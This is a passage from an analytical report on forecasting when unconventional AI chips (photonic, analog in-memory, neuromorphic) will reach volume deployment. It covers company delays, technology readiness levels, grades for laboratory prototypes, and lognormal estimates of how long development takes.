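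Unconventional AI, founded by the former Databricks executive Naveen Rao, has the most money of these companies. It raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Its chips would compute with networks of coupled oscillators, circuits whose rhythms influence one another. In June 2026 it released Un-0, an image generator that performs about as well as established models. Un-0 runs on a digital simulation of the oscillators, according to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model*. The company had no physical chip and gave no date for commercial hardware.

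In October 2026, Unconventional AI agreed to buy NeuReality, an Israeli chip startup, to get to a product faster (Nellis, 2026, *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*). Acquiring an existing chip team may save a year or more of hiring, but it can't shorten the time needed to manufacture the chips.

Unconventional AI plans to sell computing instead of chips. Customers would send prompts to its machines and get answers back over an ordinary network connection. A forecasting question that counts only chips delivered to paying customers would exclude the company even if it ran a large commercial service. Counting all chips that serve paying customers, whoever owns them, would include it.

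### Neuromorphic chips

BrainChip introduced its Akida design in 2021 and has both sold it as chips and licensed it for use in other companies' chips. On July 2, 2026, BrainChip announced that several customers had begun receiving production quantities of its AKD1500 chip for defense equipment and wearable devices. The AKD1500 draws less than 300 milliwatts.

This is probably a first paid shipment and possibly more, but the evidence doesn't establish volume deployment. Without a unit count, "production quantities" could mean hundreds of chips or hundreds of thousands. BrainChip was also shipping while the chip still had industrial and military tests to pass, so the first batches may be going into customers' prototypes. The company's 2026 accounts should narrow this down in early 2027. A small revenue figure would be hard to interpret, though, because 10,000 chips at, say, $15 each would bring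 in only $150,000.

The AKD1500 would count in a forecast about spiking or event-based chips, but not in one about chips that compute with analog physics. BrainChip describes its technology as fully digital, and the energy saving comes from skipping computations.

Innatera's Pulsar microcontroller, introduced in 2025, would pass both tests because its spiking network runs in analog circuits under digital control. In *Neuromorphic, the other AI processor*, Peddie treats BrainChip and Innatera as the two companies that have taken neuromorphic processors beyond research, but finds that the field lacks consistent production scale. Intel's and IBM's neuromorphic chips have stayed in research despite years of work. IMChip, founded in 2024, wants to use magnetic memory devices as artificial synapses and expects its first silicon around 2028.

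### Promised dates and what happened

The table lists the companies' dated promises. Where a company gave only a year, the delay is counted from December 31 of that year, which is the reading most generous to the company.

| Company | Promise | Position in December 2026 | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | In 2020: photonic accelerator on sale in fall 2021 | None on sale; sells optical links | 5 years and counting |
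| Q.ANT | In November 2024: deliveries from February 2025 | Munich installation in July 2025 | 5 months |
| EnCharge | In February 2025: first PC accelerators on the market in 2025 | Launched May 2025, no confirmed sales | 11 months and counting |
| Extropic | In October 2025: early access to Z1 in 2026 | Company now expects 2027 | About 12 months |
| BrainChip | By April 2026: volume production of the AKD1500 in 2026 | Production shipments from July 2026 | None |
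| Normal Computing | In 2025: CN201 in 2026 | No confirmed chip | Due December 31 |
| Neurophos | In January 2026: evaluation hardware in 2026 | No confirmed units | Due December 31 |
| EnCharge | In June 2026: larger deployments in late 2027 | Partners qualifying the product | Not due |
| Extropic | In summer 2026: Z1 sticks, cards and cluster in 2027 | Taped out | Not due |
| Neurophos | In January 2026: data-center pilot in 2027, commercial systems in 2028 | Preparing a small production site | Not due |
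| Normal Computing | In 2025: CN301 in late 2027 or early 2028 | Still to come | Not due |

Five promises have come due, counting Extropic's, whose date the company has already pushed back by about 12 months. BrainChip met its date and Q.ANT was 5 months late. EnCharge is 11 months late so far and will be about 24 months late if Verma's new date holds. Lightmatter is five years late and may never deliver. The median delay is about 12 months, and would be 11 if EnCharge announced its first sale tomorrow.

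The median is usable even though two of the delays haven't ended, because it depends only on the middle value. An average would not work because Lightmatter's delay would dominate it, and that delay came from a decision to sell something else.

With only five cases, the figure is not very reliable. Without BrainChip the median is 18 months, and without Lightmatter it is between 8 and 9. The promised events also differ, from early access for a few researchers to volume production. BrainChip's target was only months away when Peddie reported it, which made it easier to hit.

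Sample selection is a bigger problem. The sample includes only promises with dates, so it leaves out Unconventional AI and EnCharge's original EN100 launch, which gave no date for general availability. It also leaves out companies that closed quietly. Both omissions probably make the median too low. On the other hand, missed dates are easier to remember than kept ones, and the industry may have met some modest targets that nobody wrote about.

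Four of the five delays were about as long as the original wait, or longer. Q.ANT promised deliveries in three months and took eight. Extropic's date was up to 14 months away and slipped by about 12. This suggests either adding a year to a company's current date or doubling the wait. Adding a year would put EnCharge's larger deployments in late 2028 and Neurophos's first commercial systems in early 2029. Doubling the wait would put them in spring 2029 and early 2030. The evidence is too thin to choose between these methods, and neither allows for the chance that the company gives up or changes its product, as Lightmatter did.

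## Grading a prototype on the readiness scale

A "working prototype" can be anything from a few memory cells on a test bench to a server in a customer's data center. The technology readiness levels (TRLs) introduced earlier distinguish these cases by what engineers have tested and under what conditions. The scale applies to published papers as well as products, which is useful because some of the best-documented unconventional machines have never been on sale.

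### Nine levels, from principle to routine use

The scale grew out of NASA's trouble handing research over to its space missions. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the researcher Stan Sadin devised the first version in 1974, with seven levels that the agency formally defined only in 1989. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) reports that NASA's managers had compared successful and failed transfers and found that the successful projects had brought their technology close to flight readiness. The level a mission required depended on the part. Electronics could fly after ground tests in simulated conditions (level 5), while a propulsion system needed level 6 and preferably 7.

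John Mankins, also of NASA, later added levels 8 and 9. His *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995) gives each level an example and a rough cost, with level 8 typically the most expensive. Similarly, Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who found that most projects reached level 6 before the company had committed 10% of the total funds. Most of the cost of developing a laboratory prototype therefore comes later.

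The right-hand column below adapts NASA's levels to AI chips.

| Level | Requirement | Equivalent for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principle | Physicists report that electrical pulses can set a material's resistance |
| 2 | They have formulated an application | A paper proposes storing a network's weights in the material and simulates the result |
| 3 | Experiments confirm the critical function | A few cells multiply, and the measured currents match the prediction |
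| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | A whole array, with its converters, multiplies correctly and runs a small network |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The chip exchanges data with real memory and a host computer, and runs part of a current model at operating temperature |
| 6 | A prototype system works in a relevant environment | A full board, with its software, runs a current model under realistic load |
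| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | The board answers live requests in a customer's data center |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | The commercial board passes tests of accuracy, heat and reliability |
| 9 | The system has proved itself in actual operations | Production boards have run customers' workloads for months |

The grade applies to one design, so a company can't carry it over to its next product. Mankins gives the example of a new engine for an existing launch vehicle. The engine starts again at whatever level its own tests support. A chip company that changes its memory cell between the test chip and the commercial design also has to start again.

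### A shorter roadmap for physics-based chips

In July 2025 Aifer and colleagues proposed three phases for chips that exploit physical behavior.

1. A research group uses small proof-of-concept hardware to show that its design could beat the best methods on ordinary processors at some useful task.
2. Engineers scale the design up to problems as large as those that existing hardware handles, for example by joining many small analog tiles with digital links.
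3. They build the chips into systems alongside GPUs, using standard connections, and let programmers reach them through familiar software such as PyTorch.

The first phase fills a gap in NASA's scale, which doesn't measure whether a technology is better than the one people already use. A photonic chip could reach level 7 while being slower and more expensive than a GPU.

But an early advantage may not last. Aifer and colleagues cite an Ising machine, a device that searches for the lowest-energy arrangement of interacting two-state units. On a problem with 1,440 units, it ran over 1,000 times faster than solvers on an ordinary processor. Such prototypes often lose this advantage on larger problems because moving data on and off the chip takes too long. A phase-one result therefore supports a rating of level 3 or 4 but is weak evidence of what will happen at level 6.

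The phases correspond only roughly to levels 3–4, 4–5 and 6–7. Aifer and colleagues expected a growing number of demonstrated advantages within two years, and a forecaster can check this prediction in mid-2027. Their roadmap stops at integration, before volume manufacturing or sales.

### The official procedure

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, describes how to assign a grade in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). The guide recommends a team of three to five experts, who should come from outside the program if officials will use the grade to decide whether to continue it.

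The team first lists the critical technologies, which are the parts that are new or used in a new way and that the system needs to meet its requirements on time and on budget. Flash memory has stored data in consumer devices for decades, but an analog chip uses a flash cell to hold a weight and multiply by it, so the cell belongs on the list. Leaving out critical technologies makes a project look less risky than it is, and GAO criticized the US Navy for omitting several from its 2015 assessment of the Columbia-class submarine.

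Next the team defines the relevant environment, which has to reproduce "both the most important and most stressing aspects of the operational environment". A chip that serves a large language model would have to work in a hot, crowded rack, run continuously for days and handle many users with conversations of different lengths. A chip for earbuds would have to run on a tiny battery and tolerate changes in temperature. The first chip could reach level 5 without any evidence that it would work in earbuds.

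The team then asks for evidence, which for level 3 means laboratory measurements alongside the predicted values. Level 4 also requires an estimate of how the test hardware differs from the planned system, and level 6 requires results from a prototype close to the final configuration. The records should identify who ran the tests, and the tests should include enough repetitions for statistical significance. If the evidence is inconclusive, the team can decline to give a grade.

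When an assessment groups several critical technologies, GAO's rule is to give the group the grade of its least mature member, and GAO explicitly rules out averaging. Extending this rule from groups of technologies to a whole machine assumes that the machine fails if any critical part fails. That is sensible for an AI accelerator, which can't serve a model if its arrays work but its memory doesn't.

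An outsider can follow the same steps with a published paper, counting anything the paper leaves out as undemonstrated. The resulting grade is a minimum, since the laboratory may have made unpublished progress.

### Three laboratory machines

The IBM chip is a good first case because IBM's researchers tested a complete network on it. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory for deep neural network inference* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2023) describes the chip. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy, and states in between can represent weights. The chip has 64 crossbars of 256 × 256 cells, enough for about 4.2 million weights, and also contains the converters and activation functions.

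A network on this chip correctly classified 92.81% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would score 10%. The chip performed 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS per watt) in its fastest mode and 2.48 in a more precise mode. It is at level 4 for small-image classification because its components worked together in a laboratory. Level 5 would require tests under the conditions of real camera use, such as temperature changes and months of drift in the cells.

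The grade is lower if the target is a large language model. The feed-forward step in GPT-3 described earlier multiplies by a matrix of 12,288 × 49,152 weights, which would take 48 × 192 = 9,216 crossbars, or 144 of IBM's chips. GPT-3 has 96 layers with two such matrices each, so these matrices alone would fill 27,648 chips. A commercial design would pack weights more densely, but it would still need connections and functions that the CIFAR-10 test didn't involve.

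| Critical element for serving a language model | Evidence from IBM's chip | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbars and converters for fixed weights | Ran complete small networks | 4 |
| Programming and recalibrating a very large model | Programmed 4.2 million cells at most | 3 |
| Dividing attention and feed-forward steps between analog and digital chips | No attention in the tests | 2 |
| Links among hundreds or thousands of analog chips | Single-chip tests | 2 |

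The chip is at level 2 for this use under the least-mature rule. The same paper supports a grade of 4 or 2 for the chip, depending on the customer's purpose.

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine that encodes numbers in the brightness of microscopic LEDs. A grid of pixels adjusts each beam according to a weight, and light sensors add up the results. Analog electronics then apply the nonlinear step and send the signal back to the LEDs. This loop repeats until the values settle, without converting them to digital form on every pass.

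The hardware held 256 weights at a time and reached 4,096 by reusing the optics for successive parts of a network. It classified simple images of handwritten digits and clothing, fitted curves, and solved small versions of a medical-imaging problem and a financial problem. These results put it at level 4 for very simple images. Microsoft's estimate of about 500 TOPS per watt is a projection for a much larger machine, so it doesn't affect the grade.

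The optical computer is at level 2 for language models. The GPT-3 matrix has about 2.4 million times as many weights as the hardware can hold at once. The machine also suits networks that settle into a stable state, and most language models don't work that way. Kalinin and colleagues suggest that such networks could be good at reasoning. They have formulated this application but not yet tested it at any useful size, which is almost the definition of level 2.

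Lightmatter's photonic processor of April 2025 is the most advanced of the three. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second from a package of six chips. The package drew 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, so it achieved about 0.8 TOPS per watt. Comparing that directly with IBM's figure would be unfair to Lightmatter because the two processors work at different precisions.

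The processor ran standard networks with accuracy close to that of ordinary digital hardware, including ResNet for images, BERT for text and a program that plays Atari games. Running established models on a nearly complete processor justifies level 5 for image classification, although a strict assessor might choose 4 because the tests were in a laboratory. BERT contains attention layers, which neither of the other two machines ran. But it processes text without generating it, and it is tiny by current standards. Serving a large model would require far more memory and links among many packages, so level 3 seems fair for that use.

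| Machine | Main test | Small-image classification | Serving a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change chip | 92.81% on CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2 |
| Microsoft optical computer | Simple images, up to 4,096 weights | 4 | 2 |
| Lightmatter photonic processor | ResNet, BERT and Atari games | 5 | 3 |

Another assessor could reasonably move any of these grades by one level. Moving the last column up to 6 would take new experiments.

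### When the same number means different things

Héder argues that the scale lost much of its meaning as it spread beyond space programs. Space is a nearly constant environment, so a component that worked there in 1990 should still work there now, but computing environments change. His example is SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a message, which was thoroughly proven but became unsafe as computing got cheaper. The scale has no grade for a technology whose readiness has declined. He concludes that an IT grade is meaningful only with a stated environment and date.

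The same article contains a partial reply. Héder finds that the scale works better the more physical a discipline is, and he says it has been useful in manufacturing, weapons and energy. AI hardware falls between these fields and less physical ones, because the heat and drift that a chip must withstand stay much the same from year to year, but the models it must run change. A rating of level 6 for running a 2023 image classifier would still be true in 2030, but it might no longer be of interest.

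The definitions also vary between agencies, and GAO reproduces several of them. At level 7, the US Department of Defense calls for a prototype in its operational environment, while the Department of Energy accepts a full-scale prototype in a relevant environment. The European Union's level 9 can include competitive manufacturing, which isn't in NASA's version. A European photonics project and an American one could therefore both report level 9 after meeting quite different criteria.

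Readiness scores are often published without the method used to assign them, and the people who assign them may benefit from a particular score. European research programs have specified the levels at which a project should start and finish, so applicants have a reason to place their technology at the required level. Héder expects confusion and abuse where a field has no assessment guide of its own. Even careful assessors disagree, and *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), based on interviews with staff at seven organizations, including NASA, BP and Google, lists subjectivity and imprecision among 15 problems with the scale. A forecaster who finds "TRL 6" in a press release should look for the test behind it and grade that instead.

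### Parts that work alone and fail together

Many of the complaints in these interviews were about integration. An engineer at Alstom, which makes power systems, said a technology wasn't ready unless it worked with the equipment around it. A BP manager blamed poor handling of interfaces for many of the big mistakes he had seen. Héder recalls that NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because some components used metric units and others imperial ones, even though each component had a high grade.

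Brian Sauser and his colleagues responded with an integration readiness level, which grades each connection from 1 to 9, and a system readiness level that combines the two kinds of grade. The usual calculation divides every grade by 9. Each component *i* then receives

S_i = (1/n_i) Σ_j I_ij T_j

where T_j is the readiness of component *j*, I_ij is the readiness of the connection between *i* and *j*, and n_i is the number of components connected to *i*, including itself. A component's connection with itself counts as 1. The system's score is the average of the S_i.

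If an analog crossbar at level 4 is joined to a digital processor at level 9 by a connection at level 3, the crossbar scores (0.44 + 0.33 × 1)/2 = 0.39 and the processor scores (0.33 × 0.44 + 1)/2 = 0.57, so the system's average score is 0.48. If the crossbar were only at level 1, a principle in a physics journal, the system would still score 0.37 because the processor is mature, even though the machine couldn't run anything.

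Olechowski and colleagues report a similar objection from Jimenez and Mavris, who criticized the averaging and proposed adding integration requirements to the description of each readiness level. GAO notes that many experts think the ordinary scale already covers integration, because its upper levels require a demonstration within a system. That argument is reasonable from level 6 upward, but it doesn't help much with laboratory chips at level 4, where the troublesome connections don't exist yet. The simplest remedy is to list the connections as critical elements, as in the table for IBM's chip, and use the lowest grade as the overall grade.

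### Does the grade predict anything?

There is some evidence that readiness levels predict delays and cost overruns. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defense programs. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 before system development began finished almost on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by 32% on average and schedules slipped by 20 months. Programs that start with immature technology may also be more ambitious in other ways, so immaturity may not explain the whole difference. Another study they cite found no significant link between holding a formal readiness assessment and a program's performance. Low levels may therefore predict problems even if formal assessments don't prevent them.

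These were weapons programs with a committed buyer, which a chip startup usually lacks. A readiness grade doesn't measure demand, so the forecaster has to estimate it separately. When Lightmatter turned to optical links, its photonic processor became much less likely to reach customers soon, though it was as ready as before.

### What manufacturing readiness adds

A laboratory can publish a result from one good chip, but a company needs most of the chips on a wafer to work. The US Department of Defense therefore has a companion scale with ten grades, the manufacturing readiness level (MRL). Most grades also require a minimum TRL, because a factory can't settle its process while engineers are still changing the design. The table follows the version in GAO's guide.

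| MRL | What the maker can do | Minimum TRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Identify manufacturing problems and test solutions in principle | None stated |
| 4 | Produce the technology in a laboratory | 4 |
| 5 | Produce prototype components in production-like conditions | 5 |
| 6 | Produce a prototype system in production-like conditions | 6 |
| 7 | Produce systems or components in conditions representative of the real line | 7 |
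| 8 | Run a pilot line and begin low-rate production | 7 or 8 |
| 9 | Sustain low-rate production and begin full-rate production | 8 or 9 |
| 10 | Sustain full-rate production | 9 |

Volume deployment, at 10,000 chips a year, would require roughly MRL 9. The levels only rank the stages, so the step from 8 to 9 may be much harder than the step from 4 to 5.

Suppose a chip has 64 crossbars, each with a 99% chance of working when it leaves the factory. If the faults are independent, all 64 work in only 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%, of chips. The maker would have to throw away nearly half its chips, include spare crossbars, or sell the faulty chips for less. A single chip's accuracy, such as 92.81% on CIFAR-10, doesn't show what fraction of manufactured chips would work.

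Two prototypes with the same TRL can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to manufacture. EnCharge's capacitor design suits ordinary factories, an advantage over chips that need phase-change material on top of their transistors. Photonic processors need lasers and precise optical connections, which make packaging difficult even if the silicon is simple.

Outsiders rarely see yields, but they can check whether a commercial chip factory offers the special material or component as a standard option, whether the company names its packaging supplier, and how many chips and wafers its published measurements cover. A paper with results from one carefully chosen chip supports MRL 4 at most. Consistent measurements from hundreds of chips across several wafers from a commercial factory would be reasonable evidence for MRL 6 or 7, if the design had reached the same TRL.

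## Turning a readiness level into years

A readiness level records how far a technology has come. To predict when it will arrive, a forecaster also needs to know how long the remaining levels usually take. There seems to be no public record of this for AI chips, so the evidence has to come from aerospace and weapons programs, whose managers have used the scale for decades. In the best of those records, technologies at level 4 that eventually succeeded typically took another eight to ten years to reach level 9, though the times ranged from two years to 42.

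### The NASA and Army records

El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, used two sets of transition times. The better set covers 19 aeronautical technologies, including a de-icing system, an aircraft wing and runway grooves. Interviewers asked NASA staff how long each technology took to move from one level to the next. The records reach level 9 for 12 of the technologies and end at level 6 for the other seven. Some staff couldn't remember exact times, so the interviewers smoothed the figures. One technology is listed at 1.9 years for each of its eight steps, which looks like a total divided by eight.

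The other set covers 582 US Army technologies, but its durations come from planned schedules, which El-Khoury and Kenley read off low-resolution charts with errors of up to half a year. Most of the durations concern levels 3 to 6. The set was large enough to show that the steps of the scale differ in length. It is much less useful for estimating how long the steps take, because planned schedules can slip. The chip companies' dated promises examined earlier slipped by a median of about 12 months.

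The table summarizes the NASA times, in years.

| Step | Technologies | Median | 95% interval for the median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.5–2.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.4–1.0 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 3 to 4 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.4–1.5 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.0–2.0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 to 6 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.5–2.0 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 6 to 7 | 12 | 1.25 | 0.5–2.5 | 2.1 | 8 |
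| 7 to 8 | 12 | 1.35 | 0.5–5.0 | 2.7 | 12 |
| 8 to 9 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.3–4.0 | 2.3 | 11 |

The intervals follow a rule that El-Khoury and Kenley describe. When the 19 times are put in order, the interval runs from the fifth to the fifteenth, and with 12 times it runs from the third to the tenth. They prefer the bootstrap, which gives narrower intervals for most steps. In this method, a computer draws many new samples at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and records the median of each (Kenley and El-Khoury 2012, *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*). The spread of these medians shows how uncertain the original median is.

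Times for the step from level 5 to level 6 are the most skewed. Half the technologies took a year or less, but the mean is about two and a half years because one, the tiltrotor used in the V-22 Osprey aircraft, took 22. Without it, the mean would be about 1.4 years. Such an outlier barely affects the median, which is why El-Khoury and Kenley recommend the median for small samples. But a forecaster can't ignore the tiltrotor, because a new chip could also take far longer than most.

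The tiltrotor also distorts a finding about risk. El-Khoury and Kenley calculated the standard deviation of the time remaining to level 9, which measures how widely that time varies around its mean. It is more than 10 years from every starting level up to 5, then drops to 5.6 years from level 6. They take the drop as support for GAO's advice to bring a technology to at least level 7 before product development. Without the tiltrotor, the standard deviation is 4.6 years from level 5 and 4.4 from level 6, so the drop almost disappears. A chip that has just reached level 6 has less work left, but the NASA data give little reason to think its schedule has suddenly become predictable.

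### Does a fast start predict a fast finish?

Up to level 5, technologies that take longer over one step seem to take longer over the next. The durations of the steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 have a correlation of 0.905 on a logarithmic scale. The smoothing probably exaggerates this, since it makes a technology's steps look more alike than they were. After level 5 the pattern fades, and the durations of the last three steps have little relation to those of the early ones. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because, around level 6, a laboratory passes the technology to the people who have to build a working system.

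They tested several ways of using a technology's own past speed. The best one predicts each remaining step from the completed steps and caps unrealistically long predictions. Its typical error was 15% lower than that of always forecasting the median. They warn that the method may have been fitted to the quirks of the 19 technologies, and they advise using the median until there are more data. A photonic startup that went from a physics paper to a working array in 18 months may reach level 5 quickly, but its early speed is therefore very weak evidence of when customers will be running its chips.

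Some analysts skip the individual steps and fit a formula that converts the level directly into an expected delay or cost overrun. Published versions appear to explain 90% or more of the variation. E. H. Conrow, a critic of the practice, repeated some of the calculations and got 26% from one data set, and 52% and 2% from another after allowing for the small number of cases. The level measures work already done, and El-Khoury and Kenley point out that a technology at level 6 can still have a long and costly development ahead while one at level 2 has an easy one.

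### Modeling the spread

Development times can't be negative, and a few of them are very long. A lognormal distribution has this shape. A time *t* is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, and its probability density is

f(t) = 1 / (tσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln t − μ)² / (2σ²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln *t*. Dubos and Saleh (2010), in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio*, use this distribution for spacecraft, and El-Khoury and Kenley credit them with finding that transition times follow it. If only the mean *m* and variance *v* of the times themselves are known, the standard conversions are

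μ = ln(m² / √(v + m²)) and σ² = ln(1 + v/m²)

and any percentile of the time is exp(μ + zσ), where *z* is −1.28 for the 10th percentile, 0 for the 50th and 1.28 for the 90th.

Dubos and Saleh treat a spacecraft as a set of instruments that engineers develop in parallel. Their Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a random development time for each instrument, then adds time for integration and testing, which grows with the number of instruments, and time for shipping. This gives a distribution of delivery times. The average delivery time rises when the instruments start at lower readiness levels, and also when there are more of them, because the spacecraft can't be finished before its slowest instrument.

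Suppose an AI accelerator depends on four new elements, such as a memory cell, a converter, a package and a compiler, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by a certain date. If their delays are independent, the chance that all four are ready is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A forecast based only on the least mature element would overestimate the chance that the accelerator is ready.

*Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) applied a similar method to US warhead programs.

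1. They collected the dates on which more than 400 components reached each level, to the nearest quarter. Where a level was missing, they put it halfway between its neighbors.
2. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of the time for each step.
3. To get the time from, say, level 4 to level 8, they added the means of the four steps. They also added the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) and took the square root of the total.
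4. They simulated the components' progress with bell curves based on these figures and worked out what share would have reached level 8 by each year.

The simulation treated the first production unit as complete when 95% of components had reached level 8, on the assumption that managers could rescue or drop the last few. It indicated that a new warhead program would take longer than planned, mainly because its components started from lower levels than those of earlier programs. In slides on the same study, Metcalf and colleagues note that the data for some steps came from as few as three components, while the best-covered step had data from 70.

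They also tried the method with manufacturing readiness levels, and it failed. Components with high grades kept having production problems. Factories often raised the grade when the program reached a milestone, whether or not they could make the part. A chip company's own manufacturing grade may be similarly unreliable.

### From level 4 to level 9

IBM's phase-change chip was at level 4 for classifying small images. Twelve NASA technologies have complete records from that level to level 9, and they took 2.0, 3.0, 3.4, 4.9, 6.5, 9.5, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16 and 42 years.

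The logarithms of these totals have a mean of 2.10 and a standard deviation of 0.85, so the lognormal model gives

- 10th percentile: exp(2.10 − 1.28 × 0.85) ≈ 2.8 years
- 50th percentile: exp(2.10) ≈ 8.2 years
- 90th percentile: exp(2.10 + 1.28 × 0.85) ≈ 24 years

For a design at level 4 in December 2026, these correspond to the autumn of 2029, early 2035 and about 2051. The table compares them with the 12 totals themselves and with the results of applying the warhead study's bell-curve method to the NASA steps.

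| Method | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 totals, interpolated | 3.0 | 9.8 | 15.8 |
| Lognormal curve | 2.8 | 8.2 | 24 |
| Bell curve from added means and variances | 1.7 | 11.1 | 20.5 |

The bell curve gives a chance of about 7% that the technology reaches level 9 before it starts, which is impossible. It also assumes that the steps are independent. The tiltrotor was slow from 5 to 6, from 6 to 7 and from 8 to 9, so the real totals vary more than the method implies. The choice between the other two rows mostly affects the 90th percentile, and 12 cases are too few to settle it. The lognormal curve is safer because it allows for delays between 16 and 42 years, which a slightly larger sample would probably contain.

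Adding up the median times for the five steps underestimates the total time. The sum is 5.6 years, while the median total is 9.8. Eight of the 12 technologies had at least one step that took three years or more, but the slow steps varied between technologies, so the median for each step is short even though the typical total is long.

For serving a large language model, IBM's chip was only at level 2, and from there the median NASA total is about 13 years.

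### Adding the chance of abandonment

The NASA sample behind these percentiles contains only technologies that reached level 6 or level 9, as El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge. It leaves out, for example, any project that NASA abandoned at level 3. The percentiles therefore estimate how long a technology takes *if it succeeds*, and using them as the probability of success by a given date would be much too optimistic.

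Other sources describe the kinds of failures that such samples leave out. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) describes two technologies for the Army's Comanche helicopter, a night-vision sensor and a set of integrated electronics, that were at level 3 when the program began. About ten years later, neither had got past level 5. Ford developed a night-vision system for cars and then decided not to put it in a product. The warhead study also doesn't model the chance that a component fails or that managers drop it, and Metcalf and colleagues expect their times to be too short because the easier components finish first.

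The simplest correction is to give each remaining step a probability of completion. If p₄ is the chance that a technology at level 4 ever reaches level 5, and so on, then

P(level 9 by time t) = p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈ × F(t)

where F(t) is the share of successful technologies that finish within *t* years, here from the lognormal curve. With an 85% chance at every step, the probability of ever reaching level 9 is 0.85⁵, or 44%. The next table applies this to a chip at level 4 in December 2026.

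| Deadline | If success is certain | 95% chance per step | 85% chance per step | 70% chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 15% | 9% | 3% |
| End of 2035 | 54% | 42% | 24% | 9% |
| Ever | 100% | 77% | 44% | 17% |

The step probabilities in the table are illustrative, and failure rates of past computing hardware are a better basis for them than intuition. The probabilities can differ between steps. A startup might easily get from level 4 to level 5 on its first round of funding, then fail at level 7, when it needs a customer willing to run live requests on its boards.

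The formula also assumes that slow projects are no more likely to be abandoned than fast ones. That is doubtful for companies funded by venture capital, which have more time to run out of money if their projects are slow. Mythic nearly closed in 2022 because it ran out of money. Suppose every project had a 10% chance of being canceled each year, and the 12 NASA totals were typical of the time projects need. About 42% of the projects would then finish. The median finisher would have taken 4.9 years, even though the median project needed 9.8. Anyone who studied only the finishers would conclude that the technology matures twice as fast as it does.

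Cancellation can thus make completion times in a sample of successful projects look short, as well as hiding the failures. NASA's projects had government funding and could outlast delays that would close a startup, so the effect is probably weaker in its data than in a list of successful chip companies. A forecaster who has a yearly cancellation rate should simulate projects year by year, drawing a total time for each one and then checking whether it survives that long.

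### Whether aerospace times apply to chips

There is some evidence that the time needed to move between readiness levels is similar across industries. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It's All Rocket Science*, compared the NASA technologies with US Department of Energy projects for processing nuclear materials. They found similar times for moving from level 5 to 7 and from level 6 to 7, and concluded that one model could serve many industries.

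This is weaker support than it sounds. The nuclear projects used a different maturity scale, so Crépin and colleagues had to convert the grades. They tried 33 conversion methods and chose among them partly by how closely the converted times matched NASA's, which built in some agreement. The sample is also too small for the lack of a detected difference to show that there is none. The nuclear technologies went into use as single prototypes, so the comparison doesn't cover the last steps, where a chip company has to produce in quantity.

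In *Predicting the Efforts to Progress on the TRL Scale*, Klessova and Engell studied 38 developments based on information technology and found that each step up the scale takes more effort than the one before. They expect the increase to be steeper for physical technologies such as sensors and gentler for purely digital ones. Analog and photonic chips are closer to sensors than to software, so their increase would probably be steeper too. The study's scores measure effort, including staff time, so a well-funded company could hire more people to limit the extra time this takes. Klessova and Engell recommend recalibrating the scores for each sector with data from past projects.

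One clear advantage of chips over aircraft is that a new version takes months to make. By the rules of thumb given earlier, an ordinary chip goes from the start of commercial design to volume production in 26 to 53 months if the first version works, while the median NASA technology took more than five years to get from level 6 to level 9. But unconventional hardware will probably take longer than an ordinary chip.

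Ford's voice control, a commercial case in GAO's report, shows how long supporting hardware and customer demand can delay a working technology. The system, which lets a driver operate the windows and radio by speaking, was at levels 3 to 5 in 1983, levels 6 to 7 in 1993, level 8 in 1995 and level 9 in the 1999 Jaguar, about 16 years in all. Engineers pushed the idea from inside the company for the first ten years, but Ford committed to it only when processors had become fast enough, memory had become cheap, and customers wanted more features with fewer distractions. For comparison, Crépin and colleagues found that GPS took 11.7 years to go from level 3 to level 9.

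The other case, a solar cell from the satellite maker Hughes, is closer to chips because solar cells are also semiconductor devices. Hughes had ground-tested prototypes by 1985, which counted as level 6. It then kept the cell in the laboratory because the materials, reactors and test equipment for production weren't mature enough, and about ten years passed before the technology met the requirements of a new satellite. A memory cell that needs a material few factories handle could be delayed in the same way, even if it performs well in the laboratory.

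If EnCharge's larger deployments come in late 2027, as its chief executive expects, they will have taken about ten years from the 2017 laboratory advance, close to the NASA median from level 4. This is only a rough check from within the field, because it is a single case and isn't complete yet.

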